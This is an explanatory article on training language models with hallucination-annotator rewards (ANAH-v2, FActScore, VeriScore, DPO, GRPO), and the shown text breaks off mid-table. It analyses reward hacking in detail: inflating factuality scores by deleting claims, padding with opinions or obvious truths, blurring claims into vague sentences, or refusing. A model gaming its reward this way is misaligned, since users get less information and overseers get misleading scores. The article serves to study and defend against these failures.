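# Training language models on the verdicts of a hallucination annotator: annotator bias, circular evaluation and reward hacking

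## What is a hallucination annotator, and how is it used to train a model?

Large language models sometimes write statements that are fluent but false. Researchers call these hallucinations, which *ANAH* (Ji, Gu and colleagues, 2024) defines as "plausible-sounding but unfaithful or nonsensical information". A hallucination annotator is a second language model that labels the factual status of each sentence in the first model's answer. Developers can use the labels to measure how often the first model hallucinates. They can also turn the labels into a reward and train the first model (called the policy in reinforcement learning) to earn more of it. Further training to reduce false statements is called factuality tuning. The policy may become more accurate, or it may only learn which sentences the annotator doesn't flag, and the annotator's error count can look the same in both cases.

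The content an annotator flags as a hallucination is not necessarily false. *ANAH-v2* (Gu, Ji and colleagues, 2024), the successor to *ANAH*, instructs its annotator to flag any content that contradicts a reference document or is not supported by it. A true sentence about something the document leaves out therefore counts as a hallucination, while a false sentence that repeats an error in the document does not. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) deliberately uses a similar definition. Because sources conflict, it checks whether a source that readers trust supports a statement, rather than whether the statement is true.

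People can do this checking, but it is slow. Min and colleagues paid freelancers 15 to 25 dollars an hour to compare short biographies with Wikipedia, which cost about 4 dollars per biography. Ji and colleagues report that each human annotator needed about 20 minutes per answer. Gu and colleagues give figures of 20 minutes and 0.9 dollars per answer when OpenAI's GPT-4 drafts the labels and people correct them. Labelling all 196,930 answers in their dataset that way would have taken 65,643 hours and cost 177,237 dollars. They report that using their own annotator took about 100 hours on 32 graphics processors and cost 4,128 dollars, including training.

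Training a policy takes far more labels than measuring one. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the source of one of the training methods described below, used 64 sampled answers per question. At 20 minutes an answer, a human would need about 21 hours to check the answers to a single question. Once the policy changes, it generates new answers, and someone has to check those too.

### From a sentence to a label

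The ANAH-v2 annotator is a 7-billion-parameter model that Gu and colleagues trained partly on labels from its own earlier versions. Its labels agree with human-checked labels about nine times in ten. The model takes a question, one sentence from the answer, and a reference document such as an encyclopedia article. It then labels the sentence in three phases, which are successive turns in a single dialogue.

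In an example from Ji and colleagues, a model answers a question about Omar Khayyam's notable contributions to mathematics. The second sentence of its answer credits him with a book called "Treatise on the Circumference of a Circle" and describes it as a major work of geometry.

The annotator first determines whether the sentence contains a verifiable fact, which the prompt defines as a specific, objective point that data, research or another reliable source could confirm. The title of a book qualifies. If the sentence contains no such fact, the annotator labels it No Fact and stops. Otherwise, it extracts the relevant points from the reference document, whether they agree or conflict with the sentence. In this example, it extracts a list of Khayyam's surviving mathematical works, which includes "On the division of a quadrant of a circle" but no treatise on the circumference. Finally, it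 compares the sentence with the extracted points and picks one of three labels: No Hallucination if they agree, Contradictory if they conflict, or Unverifiable if the points neither support nor contradict the sentence.

In Ji and colleagues' data, the label is Contradictory, and the correction replaces the invented title with the real one. The label is defensible, but a stricter reader might have chosen Unverifiable, because the document says that the surviving works "include" three titles, which does not rule out a fourth.

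The whole answer has four sentences, and between them they happen to use all four labels.

| Sentence, in short | What the document offers | Label | Counts as hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khayyam was a mathematician and poet, best known for algebra and geometry | Describes his mathematics and his poetry | No Hallucination | No |
| He wrote a treatise on the circumference of a circle | Lists a work with a different title | Contradictory | Yes |
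| He worked on the theory of numbers and helped to develop the decimal system | Covers irrational numbers, nothing on decimals | Unverifiable | Yes |
| A closing wish that the reply is helpful | Nothing to check | No Fact | No |

When Gu and colleagues score an answer, they count Contradictory and Unverifiable as hallucination, but not No Hallucination or No Fact. This grouping matters because Unverifiable is a large category. In the English answers that Ji and colleagues collected from a model working without a reference document, 33% of sentences were Unverifiable, 24% were Contradictory and under 2% were No Fact. Most of what such an annotator counts as hallucination is therefore material that the reference document does not cover.

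The sentence about the decimal system also shows a limit of labelling whole sentences, since half of it has some support and half has none, but it gets one label. Min and colleagues found such mixtures in 40% of ChatGPT's sentences, which is why their method splits each sentence into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information. The prompts are also ambiguous about claims that can't be verified. The first phase classes "unverifiable statements" as non-factual content, along with opinions, while the last phase has a separate Unverifiable label. A vague claim can therefore be classed as non-factual, which doesn't count against the answer, or labelled Unverifiable, which counts as a hallucination.

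### From labels to a reward

To reward a policy one needs a number for the whole answer. The simplest is the hallucination rate, the share of sentences with a bad label:

$$h(y) = \frac{n_{\text{Contradictory}} + n_{\text{Unverifiable}}}{L}$$

where $L$ is the number of sentences in the answer $y$. The Khayyam answer has a rate of 2/4. A reward that rises as hallucination falls can then be $r = 1 - h$, here 0.5. Developers use such a score in three main ways.

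Best-of-N selection leaves the policy itself unchanged. The policy generates $N$ candidate answers $G_1, \dots, G_N$ to the same question, the annotator labels all of them, and the user gets the one with the lowest rate:

$$G^* = \underset{n \in \{1,\dots,N\}}{\arg\min}\; h(G_n)$$

Gu and colleagues tried this with 36 candidates on questions from HaluEval, a hallucination benchmark, and evaluated the selected answers with measures other than their annotator. One was natural language inference, in which a model tests whether one text follows from another. That score rose from 25.0 to 37.0 for InternLM2-7B and from 31.3 to 36.0 for LLaMA2-7B. Three other measures of agreement with the correct answer or the document changed by less than three points, so the size of the improvement depends heavily on the measure. The method also takes a lot of computation, because 36 answers must be generated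 and labeled for every user question, and it needs a suitable reference document when the question is asked.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) shifts this cost into training. It works from preference pairs, meaning two answers to one question with a mark on the better one. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, showed how to make the pairs without human labels. They sampled several answers to each prompt, gave each answer a factuality score, and in every possible pair marked the higher-scoring answer as the better one, leaving out ties. Ten answers to each of 296 biography prompts yield up to 13,320 pairs. DPO then adjusts the policy to minimise

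$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,d(y_w) - d(y_l)\,]\big)\big], \qquad d(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y_w$ the better answer and $y_l$ the worse one. $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives answer $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same quantity for a frozen copy of the starting model, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The log ratio $d(y)$ is positive if $y$ has become more likely since training began and negative if it has become less likely. The loss falls when $d(y_w)$ rises relative to $d(y_l)$. A larger coefficient $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the starting model.

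This formula uses only the order of the two scores, so it treats a pair with scores of 0.95 and 0.20 the same as a pair with 0.51 and 0.50. In the close pair, one wrong label can reverse the order. Developers can discard close pairs, but this leaves fewer pairs for training. DPO also applies one verdict to the whole answer, so true sentences in the losing answer lose probability along with the false ones. A later variant, Mask-DPO, addresses this by using the sentence labels.

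In DPO as Tian and colleagues used it, the stock of answers is fixed before training begins. Online reinforcement learning has no fixed stock. The policy writes fresh answers all through training, the annotator scores them, and the scores feed back at every step. The most common recent algorithm of this type is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced for mathematical problems. The policy produces a group of $G$ answers to one question, with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and each answer receives an "advantage":

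$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Training raises the probability of tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in answers with a negative advantage. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move any token's probability very far in one update. Older algorithms use a separate model, about the size of the policy, to estimate how good an average answer would be. GRPO saves that memory by using the group average instead. However, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that developers often run GRPO with many more answers per prompt, because the advantage comes entirely from comparing answers to the same prompt.

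Suppose four answers receive rewards of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The mean is 0.5, the standard deviation is about 0.35, and the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. If the rewards are instead 0.76, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.74, the advantages are exactly the same. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the trivial differences in the second set as much weight as the large ones in the first. When the answers are about equally good, a small error by the annotator can therefore determine which of them the policy learns to imitate.

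The advantage above is the same for every token of an answer. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version with a reward at the end of each reasoning step, in which a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards for its own step and all later ones. Sentence labels suit this version well because each sentence can be treated as a step, so the penalty for a false claim falls nearer to the claim.

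### The penalty for drift, and reward hacking

A policy that maximises a reward and nothing else may wander off into text that scores well and reads badly. The usual restraint is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In the form that Tian and colleagues give, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y) - \beta\, d(y)\,]$$

where $d(y)$ is the same log ratio as in the DPO loss. An answer exactly as likely as before costs nothing. One that has become ten times as likely costs 2.3 times $\beta$. The average of the log ratio over the policy's own answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and most papers call this the KL penalty.

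How much it restrains depends on $\beta$. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the policy that solves the problem exactly:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. Take two answers that the starting model would give equally often, with rewards 0.5 apart. With $\beta = 1$ the better-scoring answer ends up 1.6 times as likely as the other. With $\beta = 0.1$ it ends up 148 times as likely. Whatever the annotator favours by mistake, it gets the same multiplier. The penalty limits how far the policy moves and has no bearing on the direction, so it slows the approach to truer answers just as much as the approach to answers that merely score well.

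DPO includes the penalty implicitly, through $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in its loss. The original form of GRPO subtracts it explicitly, with a coefficient of 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*. Practice now varies. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), on mathematics with software tools, omits the penalty, while *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) states the objective with it included.

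The penalty is meant to limit reward hacking, or gaming, which means raising the reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the true objective $r^*$, which nobody can compute, from the proxy reward $\tilde{r}$ that training uses instead. Its formal definition of reward hacking is narrower than the everyday one, because it requires that training shift probability towards outputs that maximise $\tilde{r}$ while $r^*$ gets worse. The everyday definition also covers a policy whose score rises while its truthfulness stays the same, which is nearly as misleading for someone relying on the score.

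In the Khayyam answer, two of the four sentences contain hallucinations, so the reward is 0.5. The policy could raise the reward to 1 by giving the real title and cutting the claim about the decimal system. It could also replace both bad sentences with courtesies. The answer would then have one safe sentence and three with nothing to check, so its hallucination rate would be 0/4 and its reward would also be 1, even though the reader would learn less from it than from the original.

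### How the method developed

The idea of scoring long answers piece by piece took hold with *FActScore* in 2023. Min and colleagues divide an answer $y$ into a list of atomic facts $\mathcal{A}_y$ and compute the share that a knowledge source $\mathcal{C}$ supports:

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}_y|} \sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}_y} \mathbb{I}\,[\,\mathcal{C} \text{ supports } a\,]$$

The indicator $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 when the source supports the fact and 0 when it does not. The formula measures factual precision. On biographies checked against Wikipedia, human annotators gave InstructGPT 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and the search-based PerplexityAI 71.5%. An automated version, which uses a language model instead of human checkers, came within two percentage points of the human scores and made it practical to grade thousands of answers. Min and colleagues note that the formula does not measure recall,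 so a model that often declines to answer, or that states fewer facts, may score higher. This limitation is more serious when the score is used to train a model than when it is only used to measure one.

Within the year, Tian and colleagues used *FActScore* to rank the answers in their preference pairs and trained on those pairs with DPO. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this cut wrong facts per biography from 12.2 to 3.8 in Llama-1, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, and raised correct facts slightly, from 13.8 to 14.8. That is a good result, since a model that simply said less would have lowered both numbers. Because these counts came from the same metric that had ranked the training pairs, they also hired human raters, who put accuracy at 58% before factuality tuning and 85% after it. A variant with no reference document scored each claim by how consistently the model repeated it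 when sampled again. It cut wrong facts further, to 2.9, but correct facts also fell, to 10.6.

*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) found that the usual rewards for training models to be helpful favour longer and more detailed answers, which contain more false claims. In an experiment with the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2, the reward came from the model's own ratings of how well an answer followed the instruction. After DPO on that reward, an automatic judge preferred the model's answers to the earlier model's in 73% of comparisons. The biographies it wrote also became about a fifth longer. Correct facts per biography rose from 21.1 to 24.6 and wrong facts from 26.8 to 35.0, so the model added more than two wrong facts for each additional correct one.

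Adding preference pairs from a separate factuality reward reduced errors to 30.3, with 23.7 correct facts and no worse results from the judge. Training on the factuality pairs alone reduced errors further, to 23.9, but correct facts fell to 19.8 and the answers followed instructions less well than after the general training. Lin and colleagues interpret this as a conflict between a reward for detail and a reward for avoiding false claims.

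Most later work trains a policy on its own answers, and a pilot experiment in the same paper, on the smaller Llama-2 7B, shows why. Lin and colleagues built pairs in which the better answer came from a model with access to retrieved documents, which made it more factual, and the worse one came from the model without them. After DPO on these pairs, the policy made 34.9 errors per biography, up from 23.7. They attribute the increase to facts in the better answers that the policy had never learned, because imitating those answers trained it to make claims it had no basis for. DPO on pairs of the policy's own answers, ranked by *FActScore*, lowered errors slightly.

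The metric is still in use, for instance in the open-source *OpenFActScore* (2025). In training, attention has moved from fixed preference pairs towards online reinforcement learning. GRPO comes from work on mathematics, where a simple rule can often compare the final answer with a known solution. No such rule exists for a biography or a medical explanation, and an annotator with a reference document is the nearest substitute. Comparing the answer with the document still relies on a language model's judgement, though, and Wang and colleagues warn that a reward from an AI judge carries over that judge's blind spots. Online training makes this problem worse, because the policy's answers look less and less like the annotator's training data. *DeepSeekMath* tried to reduce the same problem in mathematics by repeatedly retraining the reward model on the policy's latest answers, with 10% of older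 data mixed in.

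## Which answers score well without being more accurate?

Some answers score better without being more accurate, even when the annotator makes no mistakes, because the score depends on which labels count against an answer and on what the developer divides by. Anyone can therefore work out the incentives on paper before training a model.

### One answer, three ways of counting

If an answer has five right sentences and five wrong ones, and the annotator labels all ten correctly, the rule that Gu and colleagues use gives a reward of 50%, because half the sentences count as hallucination. The policy could change this answer in several ways. The table shows each version's score under that rule, under the same rule with No Fact sentences left out of the ratio, and under a plain count of supported sentences.

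| Version of the answer | Share not flagged | Same share, without No Fact sentences | Supported sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: five right, five wrong | 5/10 = 50% | 5/10 = 50% | 5 |
| Wrong five corrected | 10/10 = 100% | 10/10 = 100% | 10 |
| Wrong five deleted | 5/5 = 100% | 5/5 = 100% | 5 |
| Wrong five replaced with opinions | 10/10 = 100% | 5/5 = 100% | 5 |
| Ten opinions added, errors kept | 15/20 = 75% | 5/10 = 50% | 5 |
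| Ten obvious truths added, errors kept | 15/20 = 75% | 15/20 = 75% | 15 |

A reader would want the corrected version, but in the first column it gets the same score as two versions that contain half as many facts. The padded answer gains 25 points without correcting any of its errors.

Leaving No Fact sentences out of the ratio stops a model from raising its score by padding answers with opinions, but the model can still earn full marks by deleting incorrect sentences or by giving only one correct sentence. An answer that contains only opinions, or only "I don't know", has a ratio of 0/0, so the developer has to choose its score. If the score is 1, such an answer counts as perfect, and if it is 0, the answer scores the same as one full of errors.

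Only the plain count ranks the corrected answer above the shortened one. But it doesn't penalize errors, so the original and the shortened answer tie at 5, and a policy can always raise its score by guessing. A hundred guesses, each with a 5% chance of being correct, add about five to the count. The obvious truths in the last row ("he was a person", "he lived in the past") raise the score in all three columns.

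Training moves in small steps, so the effect of changing a single sentence matters too. Deleting one wrong sentence from the original raises the reward from 50% to 55.6% (four flagged sentences out of nine). Correcting the sentence or replacing it with an opinion raises the reward to 60%. Replacing it with an opinion gains almost twice as much as deleting it and, unlike correcting it, doesn't require the policy to produce the right fact.

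The ratio also sets a rule for when a new sentence is worth adding. Suppose an answer has $L$ sentences, $B$ of them flagged, so that its reward is $r = 1 - B/L$. The policy considers one more sentence, which has a probability $p$ of passing the annotator. The expected share of flagged sentences changes from $B/L$ to $(B + 1 - p)/(L + 1)$, and a little algebra gives

$$\frac{B + 1 - p}{L + 1} < \frac{B}{L} \iff p > 1 - \frac{B}{L} = r$$

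Adding a sentence raises an answer's expected score only if the sentence's chance of passing is higher than the current score. A claim with a 60% chance of passing therefore helps an answer that scores 50% but hurts one that scores 90%. As training raises scores, the reward increasingly favors leaving out any claim that isn't nearly certain to pass. A plain opinion almost never lowers the score, because its chance of passing is close to 100%.

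Three of the versions tie at 100%, so the scores alone don't determine which one the policy would learn. Suppose GRPO samples the first five versions in the table as one group. Their rewards have a mean of 0.85 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The original gets an advantage of −1.75 and the padded version −0.5, while the corrected, shortened and opinion-filled versions each get +0.75, so the update favours all three equally. Adding a KL penalty doesn't change this, because answers with equal rewards keep their starting proportions relative to each other. If the starting model writes the shortened version ten times as often as the corrected one, so does the trained model. What replaces the errors therefore depends on how often the starting model already writes each version, and a model that has just got five facts wrong probably rarely writes the corrected one.

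Leaving No Fact sentences out of the ratio changes the hallucination rate little in ordinary text. In the English answers that Ji and colleagues collected from a model without a reference document, it would raise the rate from 57.0% to 58.0%. In the Chinese answers, where No Fact is a little more common, the rate would rise from 63.9% to 66.8%. A developer who only wants to measure an existing model can therefore include these sentences or leave them out. The choice matters more when training rewards the policy for writing more of them.

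### Two meanings of "unverifiable"

A policy can also make claims vaguer instead of replacing them with opinions. The score of a vague claim depends on which phase the annotator handles it in.

Under the ANAH-v2 prompts, an unverifiable statement isn't penalized if the annotator identifies it in the first phase, but it counts as a hallucination if the annotator identifies it in the third. These rules would be consistent if the first phase covered statements that no source could settle and the third covered statements that this particular document doesn't settle, but the prompts don't draw that distinction. The annotator also has to make the first decision before it has seen the document.

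The policy can make a false sentence less likely to be penalised by rewriting it to say less. In the Khayyam answer, the sentence that names an invented treatise is labelled Contradictory in the data. Suppose the policy rewrites it as "His work on geometry had a lasting influence on the field". An annotator could reasonably class this as a subjective judgement and label it No Fact. The annotator could just as reasonably class it as a historical claim, find no support in the extracted points and label it Unverifiable. In an answer of four sentences, the difference is worth 25 points of reward. If the policy then makes the sentence even vaguer, as in "His gift for geometry was extraordinary", the first phase will very likely label it No Fact.

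There is some evidence that vague sentences get labelled No Fact. When Ji and colleagues compared GPT-4's labels with human ones, agreement was 90% for No Hallucination, 84% for Contradictory and 76% for Unverifiable, but only 29% for No Fact. GPT-4 tended to apply No Fact wrongly to sentences with unclear references and to sentences that summarise. A policy that blurred its claims would produce sentences like these. The evidence is limited because No Fact is a rare label, so the 29% figure rests on few cases. GPT-4 also used the older ANAH prompt, which required every judgement in a single turn, and the trained ANAH-v2 annotator may make this mistake less often.

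The voting procedure could widen the gap. To make labels more reliable when building their dataset, Gu and colleagues run the annotator 32 times on each sentence and keep the most common label. A vague sentence might be labelled No Fact 12 times, Unverifiable 10 times and Contradictory 10 times. No Fact would win, even though 20 of the 32 runs flagged the sentence as hallucination. A developer who uses this vote to compute a reward can avoid the problem by adding the counts for the two hallucination labels together before picking the winner.

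### True statements that the document omits

Counting Unverifiable as hallucination also penalizes true statements that the document doesn't cover. If all ten sentences in the earlier example were true but the document covered only five, the reward would again be 50%, and the policy could reach 100% by deleting the other five.

A claim passes only if it is true and the document covers it. If the policy is 95% sure of a fact, and documents of this kind mention such facts 60% of the time, the chance of passing is 0.95 × 0.6 = 57%. If the answer's reward is already above 57%, adding the fact lowers the expected score. The policy therefore learns which facts encyclopedias tend to include, as well as which are true.

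The measurements in *ANAH-v2* suggest the size of the effect but don't isolate it. Qwen1.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba, had a hallucination rate of 68.8% without the reference document and 5.3% with the document in its prompt. Most of that drop may well be a real gain in accuracy, since the prompt contained the facts. But a model that writes from the document is also less likely to mention anything outside it, so part of the drop may come from its answers covering the same material as the document.

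The dataset's design limits this problem. Ji and colleagues generated questions that the reference document fully answers, so a direct, correct answer rarely needs outside material, and the penalty falls mainly on extra context, examples and asides. A developer who trains on real users' questions can't be sure that the document will answer them, and if it is a poor match, the annotator could label most of a good answer as hallucination.

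The alternative is to stop penalising Unverifiable sentences, but then inventions that nobody has documented also go unpenalised. A made-up book by a minor poet, for example, conflicts with nothing, while one by a famous mathematician might conflict with a list of his works. Whether to penalise claims the document doesn't cover depends on how many of them are true. If nine in ten are, penalising them mostly removes good material, but if only one in ten is, leaving them unpenalised mostly protects fabrication. The Unverifiable label can't be used to estimate that proportion, because it records only that the document doesn't cover the claim.

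### What other schemes leave free of charge

Other factuality measures draw these distinctions differently. SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, works like *FActScore* but checks claims against web searches instead of Wikipedia. In both, an unsupported claim counts against the answer. Both exclude text that yields no claims from the ratio, as in the middle column of the ten-sentence table.

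VeriScore is a similar metric that extracts only verifiable claims. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) built their own version to use as a reward. Their extraction prompt excludes opinions, advice, instructions, personal experiences and pure speculation. A second prompt classifies each claim as supported, contradicted or inconclusive, and only supported claims earn credit.

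These prompts reward vagueness less than the ANAH-v2 labels do, for two reasons. A hedge such as "may be" doesn't keep a claim off the list, because the extractor records the underlying association anyway. And a claim with no clear subject, such as one about "the approach", counts as inconclusive, which carries a penalty. GPT-4, by contrast, tended to give sentences with unclear references the No Fact label, which carries none.

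Chen and colleagues also tried counting every claim the evidence doesn't contradict, because search results are noisy. If the search returns only irrelevant pages, every answer gets the same score, so the policy isn't penalised for the search engine's failure. However, invented claims that the evidence doesn't address now count in the answer's favour.

Their main proposal drops the ratio. A verifier model compares the whole answer with retrieved passages and returns 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds any. Its prompt states that "omitting information is not a factual error". Suppose the evidence contradicts all five wrong sentences in the example. The original then scores 0, and adding any number of opinions doesn't change that. Deleting all five errors or replacing them with opinions still raises the score to 1. Correcting only four of them leaves it at 0.

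An all-or-nothing score also favors short answers more than a ratio does. If an answer contains eight claims, each with an independent 90% chance of escaping contradiction, the whole answer passes only 43% of the time. Every added claim that might be contradicted lowers that chance, whereas adding a fairly safe claim can still raise a ratio. With the all-or-nothing score, only the penalty for drifting from the starting model discourages the policy from leaving out uncertain details. Chen and colleagues saw overly short answers when that penalty was weak.

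The verifier may also pass errors on side topics, because its evidence is less likely to contain text that contradicts them. To save time during training, up to ten web pages per question were stored in advance. These pages were found by searching with an existing good answer to the question, so they are likely to cover what that answer covers.

Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) used a judge at the opposite extreme in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* to label data for F-DPO, a variant of DPO. They instructed OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to fail any answer that is "vague, incomplete, unsupported, or unverifiable", or that lacks critical facts. Taken literally, this instruction would fail the padded answer and probably the shortened and opinion-filled ones, and pass only the corrected version.

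The judge, GPT-4o-mini, receives only the question and the answer, with no reference document, so "unverifiable" can only mean that the judge can't confirm the claim. A precise and confident falsehood passes if the judge fails to detect it. The strict standard also gives an answer with one slip the same label as an answer that is wrong throughout. In 10,000 of the 45,000 training pairs, both answers failed, and F-DPO kept the original preference between them, whatever the reason for it was.

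| Scheme | A claim the evidence doesn't cover | An opinion or a courtesy | What costs nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANAH-v2 labels, as Gu and colleagues score them | Counts against | Counts in favour | Omissions, opinions, vague sentences that become No Fact |
| *FActScore* and SAFE | Counts against | Not counted | Omissions, obvious claims, repetition |
| VeriScore, in the version by Chen and colleagues | Counts against | Not counted | Omissions, true but irrelevant claims, safe generalities |
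| Share of claims not contradicted | Counts in favour | Not counted | The same, plus undocumented inventions |
| Binary contradiction check | No effect | No effect | Omissions, "I don't know", undocumented inventions |
| Strict judge of Chaduvula and colleagues | Fails the answer if the judge can't confirm it | Likely to fail if vague | Errors the judge doesn't recognise |

A judge without a document may also score answers on things other than accuracy. To test the trained models, Chaduvula and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini a much milder prompt, which asks mainly whether an answer contains clearly false claims. In one example, a user asks for a guide to breaking a government agency's encryption. An answer that went along with the request got 1 out of 10 for factuality, while one that refused got 9. The judge's stated reason for the low score was that the answer promoted illegal and unethical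 actions. Refusing may well be the better response, but a refusal contains very little that could be true or false, so a policy could raise its factuality score by refusing more often.

### Obvious and repeated claims

In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) directly tested the case in the last row of the ten-sentence table, where obvious truths raise every score. They asked whether a model could reach a high *FActScore* while saying almost nothing. They wrote a few biographies by hand in two styles. One stated only obvious facts, and the other repeated easy facts in different words and listed alternatives where the answer was uncertain. They had Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter open model, produce more text in each style, then fine-tuned both Mistral and the much weaker GPT-2 (2019) to write that way.

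| Score on biographies | Mistral, ordinary | Mistral, obvious | Mistral, repetitive | GPT-2, obvious | GPT-2, repetitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *FActScore* | 54.0% | 83.0% | 78.0% | 82.2% | 35.4% |
| *FActScore* with CORE filter | 49.6% | 36.2% | 21.9% | 0.7% | 5.4% |
| SAFE | 61.7% | 84.8% | 80.6% | 70.3% | 36.0% |
| SAFE with CORE filter | 61.3% | 29.6% | 14.5% | 0.4% | 4.4% |

GPT-2 has very little information about most of these people, yet it scored 82% by stating the obvious, while Mistral scored 54% without gaming the score. Repetition didn't work for GPT-2, and Jiang and colleagues suggest this is because a model needs at least one true fact to repeat.

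They also corrupted ordinary answers by making each supported claim false with a probability of one half, then appended obvious or repetitive sentences. With enough padding, the corrupted answers scored higher than the originals. This is the same effect as in the padded row of the example, but with real text. Padding works even though *FActScore* ignores opinions, because an obvious truth counts as a claim and the evidence supports it.

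CORE, the filter in the table, removes such claims before anyone checks them. It selects the set of claims with the greatest total weight, subject to two main conditions. No claim in the set may follow from another, which removes paraphrases, and most of the claims must really follow from the sentences they came from. The weight measures how surprising a claim is to someone who knows only trivial things about the topic:

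$$w(c) = -\log P(c \mid H)$$

Here $H$ is a list of statements that hold for almost any subject, such as "this is a person" or "this person is famous". A claim with a probability of 0.99 given that list has a weight of about 0.01, while one with a probability of 0.05 has a weight of about 3. Claims that follow from the list drop out. The weighting also penalizes a policy that hedges by asserting every possibility. If an answer states that a coin landed heads and also that it landed tails, the filter keeps the combined claim, which is false, so the score is 0% instead of 50%.

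On medical questions, the filter lowered the score of Mistral's ordinary answers from 83.4% to 71.3%, so it also removes claims from text that nobody had tampered with. The score is still a ratio and doesn't penalize omissions, so an answer containing a single surprising and correct claim would still score 100%.

These models wrote empty text because Jiang and colleagues trained them to. The experiment shows that the metric rewards such text, but not that a policy trained on the metric would discover it. Chen and colleagues did find, however, that a model trained on VeriScore drifted towards safe generalities. Repetition has little effect on the scores of ordinary answers. *DnDScore* (2024) used CORE to remove duplicate claims under several methods of splitting up answers, and *FActScore* moved by less than two percent under all but one method, where it fell by almost four percent. As with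 No Fact sentences, a loophole can have little effect on existing models' scores and still be large enough for a trained policy to exploit.

### When saying less is the right answer

A model can give a shorter answer without gaming the reward. If it doesn't know where a poet studied, leaving the university out is better than inventing one, and a reward that never favoured omission would encourage fabrication.

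Whether a claim is worth stating depends on how much an error would harm the reader. Suppose a false claim does $\lambda$ times as much harm as a true one does good. A claim with probability $p$ of being true is then worth stating if $p > \lambda/(1+\lambda)$. If the harm and the good are equal, the threshold is 50%. If an error is nine times as bad, as it might be for the dose of a drug, the threshold is 90%. Under the hallucination ratio, the threshold is instead the answer's current score, regardless of the stakes. A policy that already scores 95% would leave out a claim that is 90% likely to be true, even in reply to a casual question about films.

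The manner of saying less matters as well. Compare three ways of handling the poet's education:

- "I don't know where she studied" tells the reader that there is a gap and where it is.
- Leaving the subject out asserts nothing false, but a reader may take the answer as complete, especially if the question asked for a full list.
- "Her education shaped her later work" sounds like information, would fit almost any poet, and hides the fact that the model doesn't know.

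The last of these is evasion, though vague wording isn't always evasive. "She studied somewhere in northern Italy" is less precise than the name of a university, but it rules out most of the world and could turn out to be false. If that is all the model knows, it is the right thing to say. A useful test is whether any discovery could show the sentence to be wrong. The CORE weight is a rough measure of this, and is near zero for a claim that would hold for nearly anyone.

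Chen and colleagues report a case that looks mostly like honest omission. After training with their binary check, a model's biographies contained an average of 13.6 claims instead of 30.0, while correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. Nearly all the lost claims were therefore wrong or unsupported. The count treats obvious and detailed claims alike, so the remaining correct claims could in principle be less informative. On general questions, however, a judge that rates overall quality preferred the trained model's answers about as often as before, which is evidence against this.

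Their test on short questions is more direct, because the model can openly decline to answer. On PopQA, a set of questions about well-known and obscure subjects, the trained model declined 55% of the time. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was 40.2%, up from 22.3% before training. When the prompt required an answer to every question, accuracy barely changed, from 20.2% before training to 20.6% after. The model had kept its knowledge and was mostly declining questions it would have got wrong.

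The label schemes can't distinguish an honest admission of ignorance from an evasive answer. Under the ANAH-v2 labels, "I don't know where she studied" would probably be No Fact, and "Her education shaped her later work" might be too, in which case both earn full credit. The binary check also passes both. The strict judge would fail the evasive sentence for being vague, but it is also instructed to fail incomplete answers, so it would probably fail an honest "I don't know" too.

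## Where do the annotator's errors come from, and what does training do with them?

The incentives described so far exist even when every label is correct, but in practice about one label in ten is wrong. Gu and colleagues report that the ANAH-v2 annotator agrees with the human-checked label on 89.55% of the sentences in its own test set, compared with 86.97% for GPT-4. If the errors were random, a policy could still learn mostly the right things from the remaining labels. The harm depends on which sentences the annotator mislabels and whether the policy can learn to write more of them.

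### How often the labels are wrong

The annotator's lead over GPT-4 is small. Every accuracy that Gu and colleagues give for their annotator is a multiple of 1/660, so the test set probably has 660 sentences, and the 2.6-point lead is about 17 of them. Sampling error alone gives the annotator's 89.55% accuracy a margin of about 2.3 points either way. That accuracy also depends on the 32-run vote, and it drops to 88.03% with a single pass, which a developer scoring millions of sentences is more likely to use.

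The annotator's accuracy is 81.54% on the English benchmark HaluEval and 94.44% on the Chinese benchmark HalluQA, both built by other researchers. On these benchmarks it only has to decide whether an answer contains a hallucination, so a coin flip would score 50%.

A developer can't work out from an annotator's overall accuracy how many false sentences it lets through. The best published evidence on this comes from the older ANAH annotators, because Ji and colleagues printed the full table of errors for two designs with 20 billion parameters. One writes out its label along with the evidence. The other is a plain classifier, which is faster and which they built with reinforcement learning in mind. A sentence "passes" here if the annotator labels it No Hallucination or No Fact.

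| Human-checked label | Sentences | Passed by the annotator that writes | Passed by the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Hallucination | 889 | 91% | 90% |
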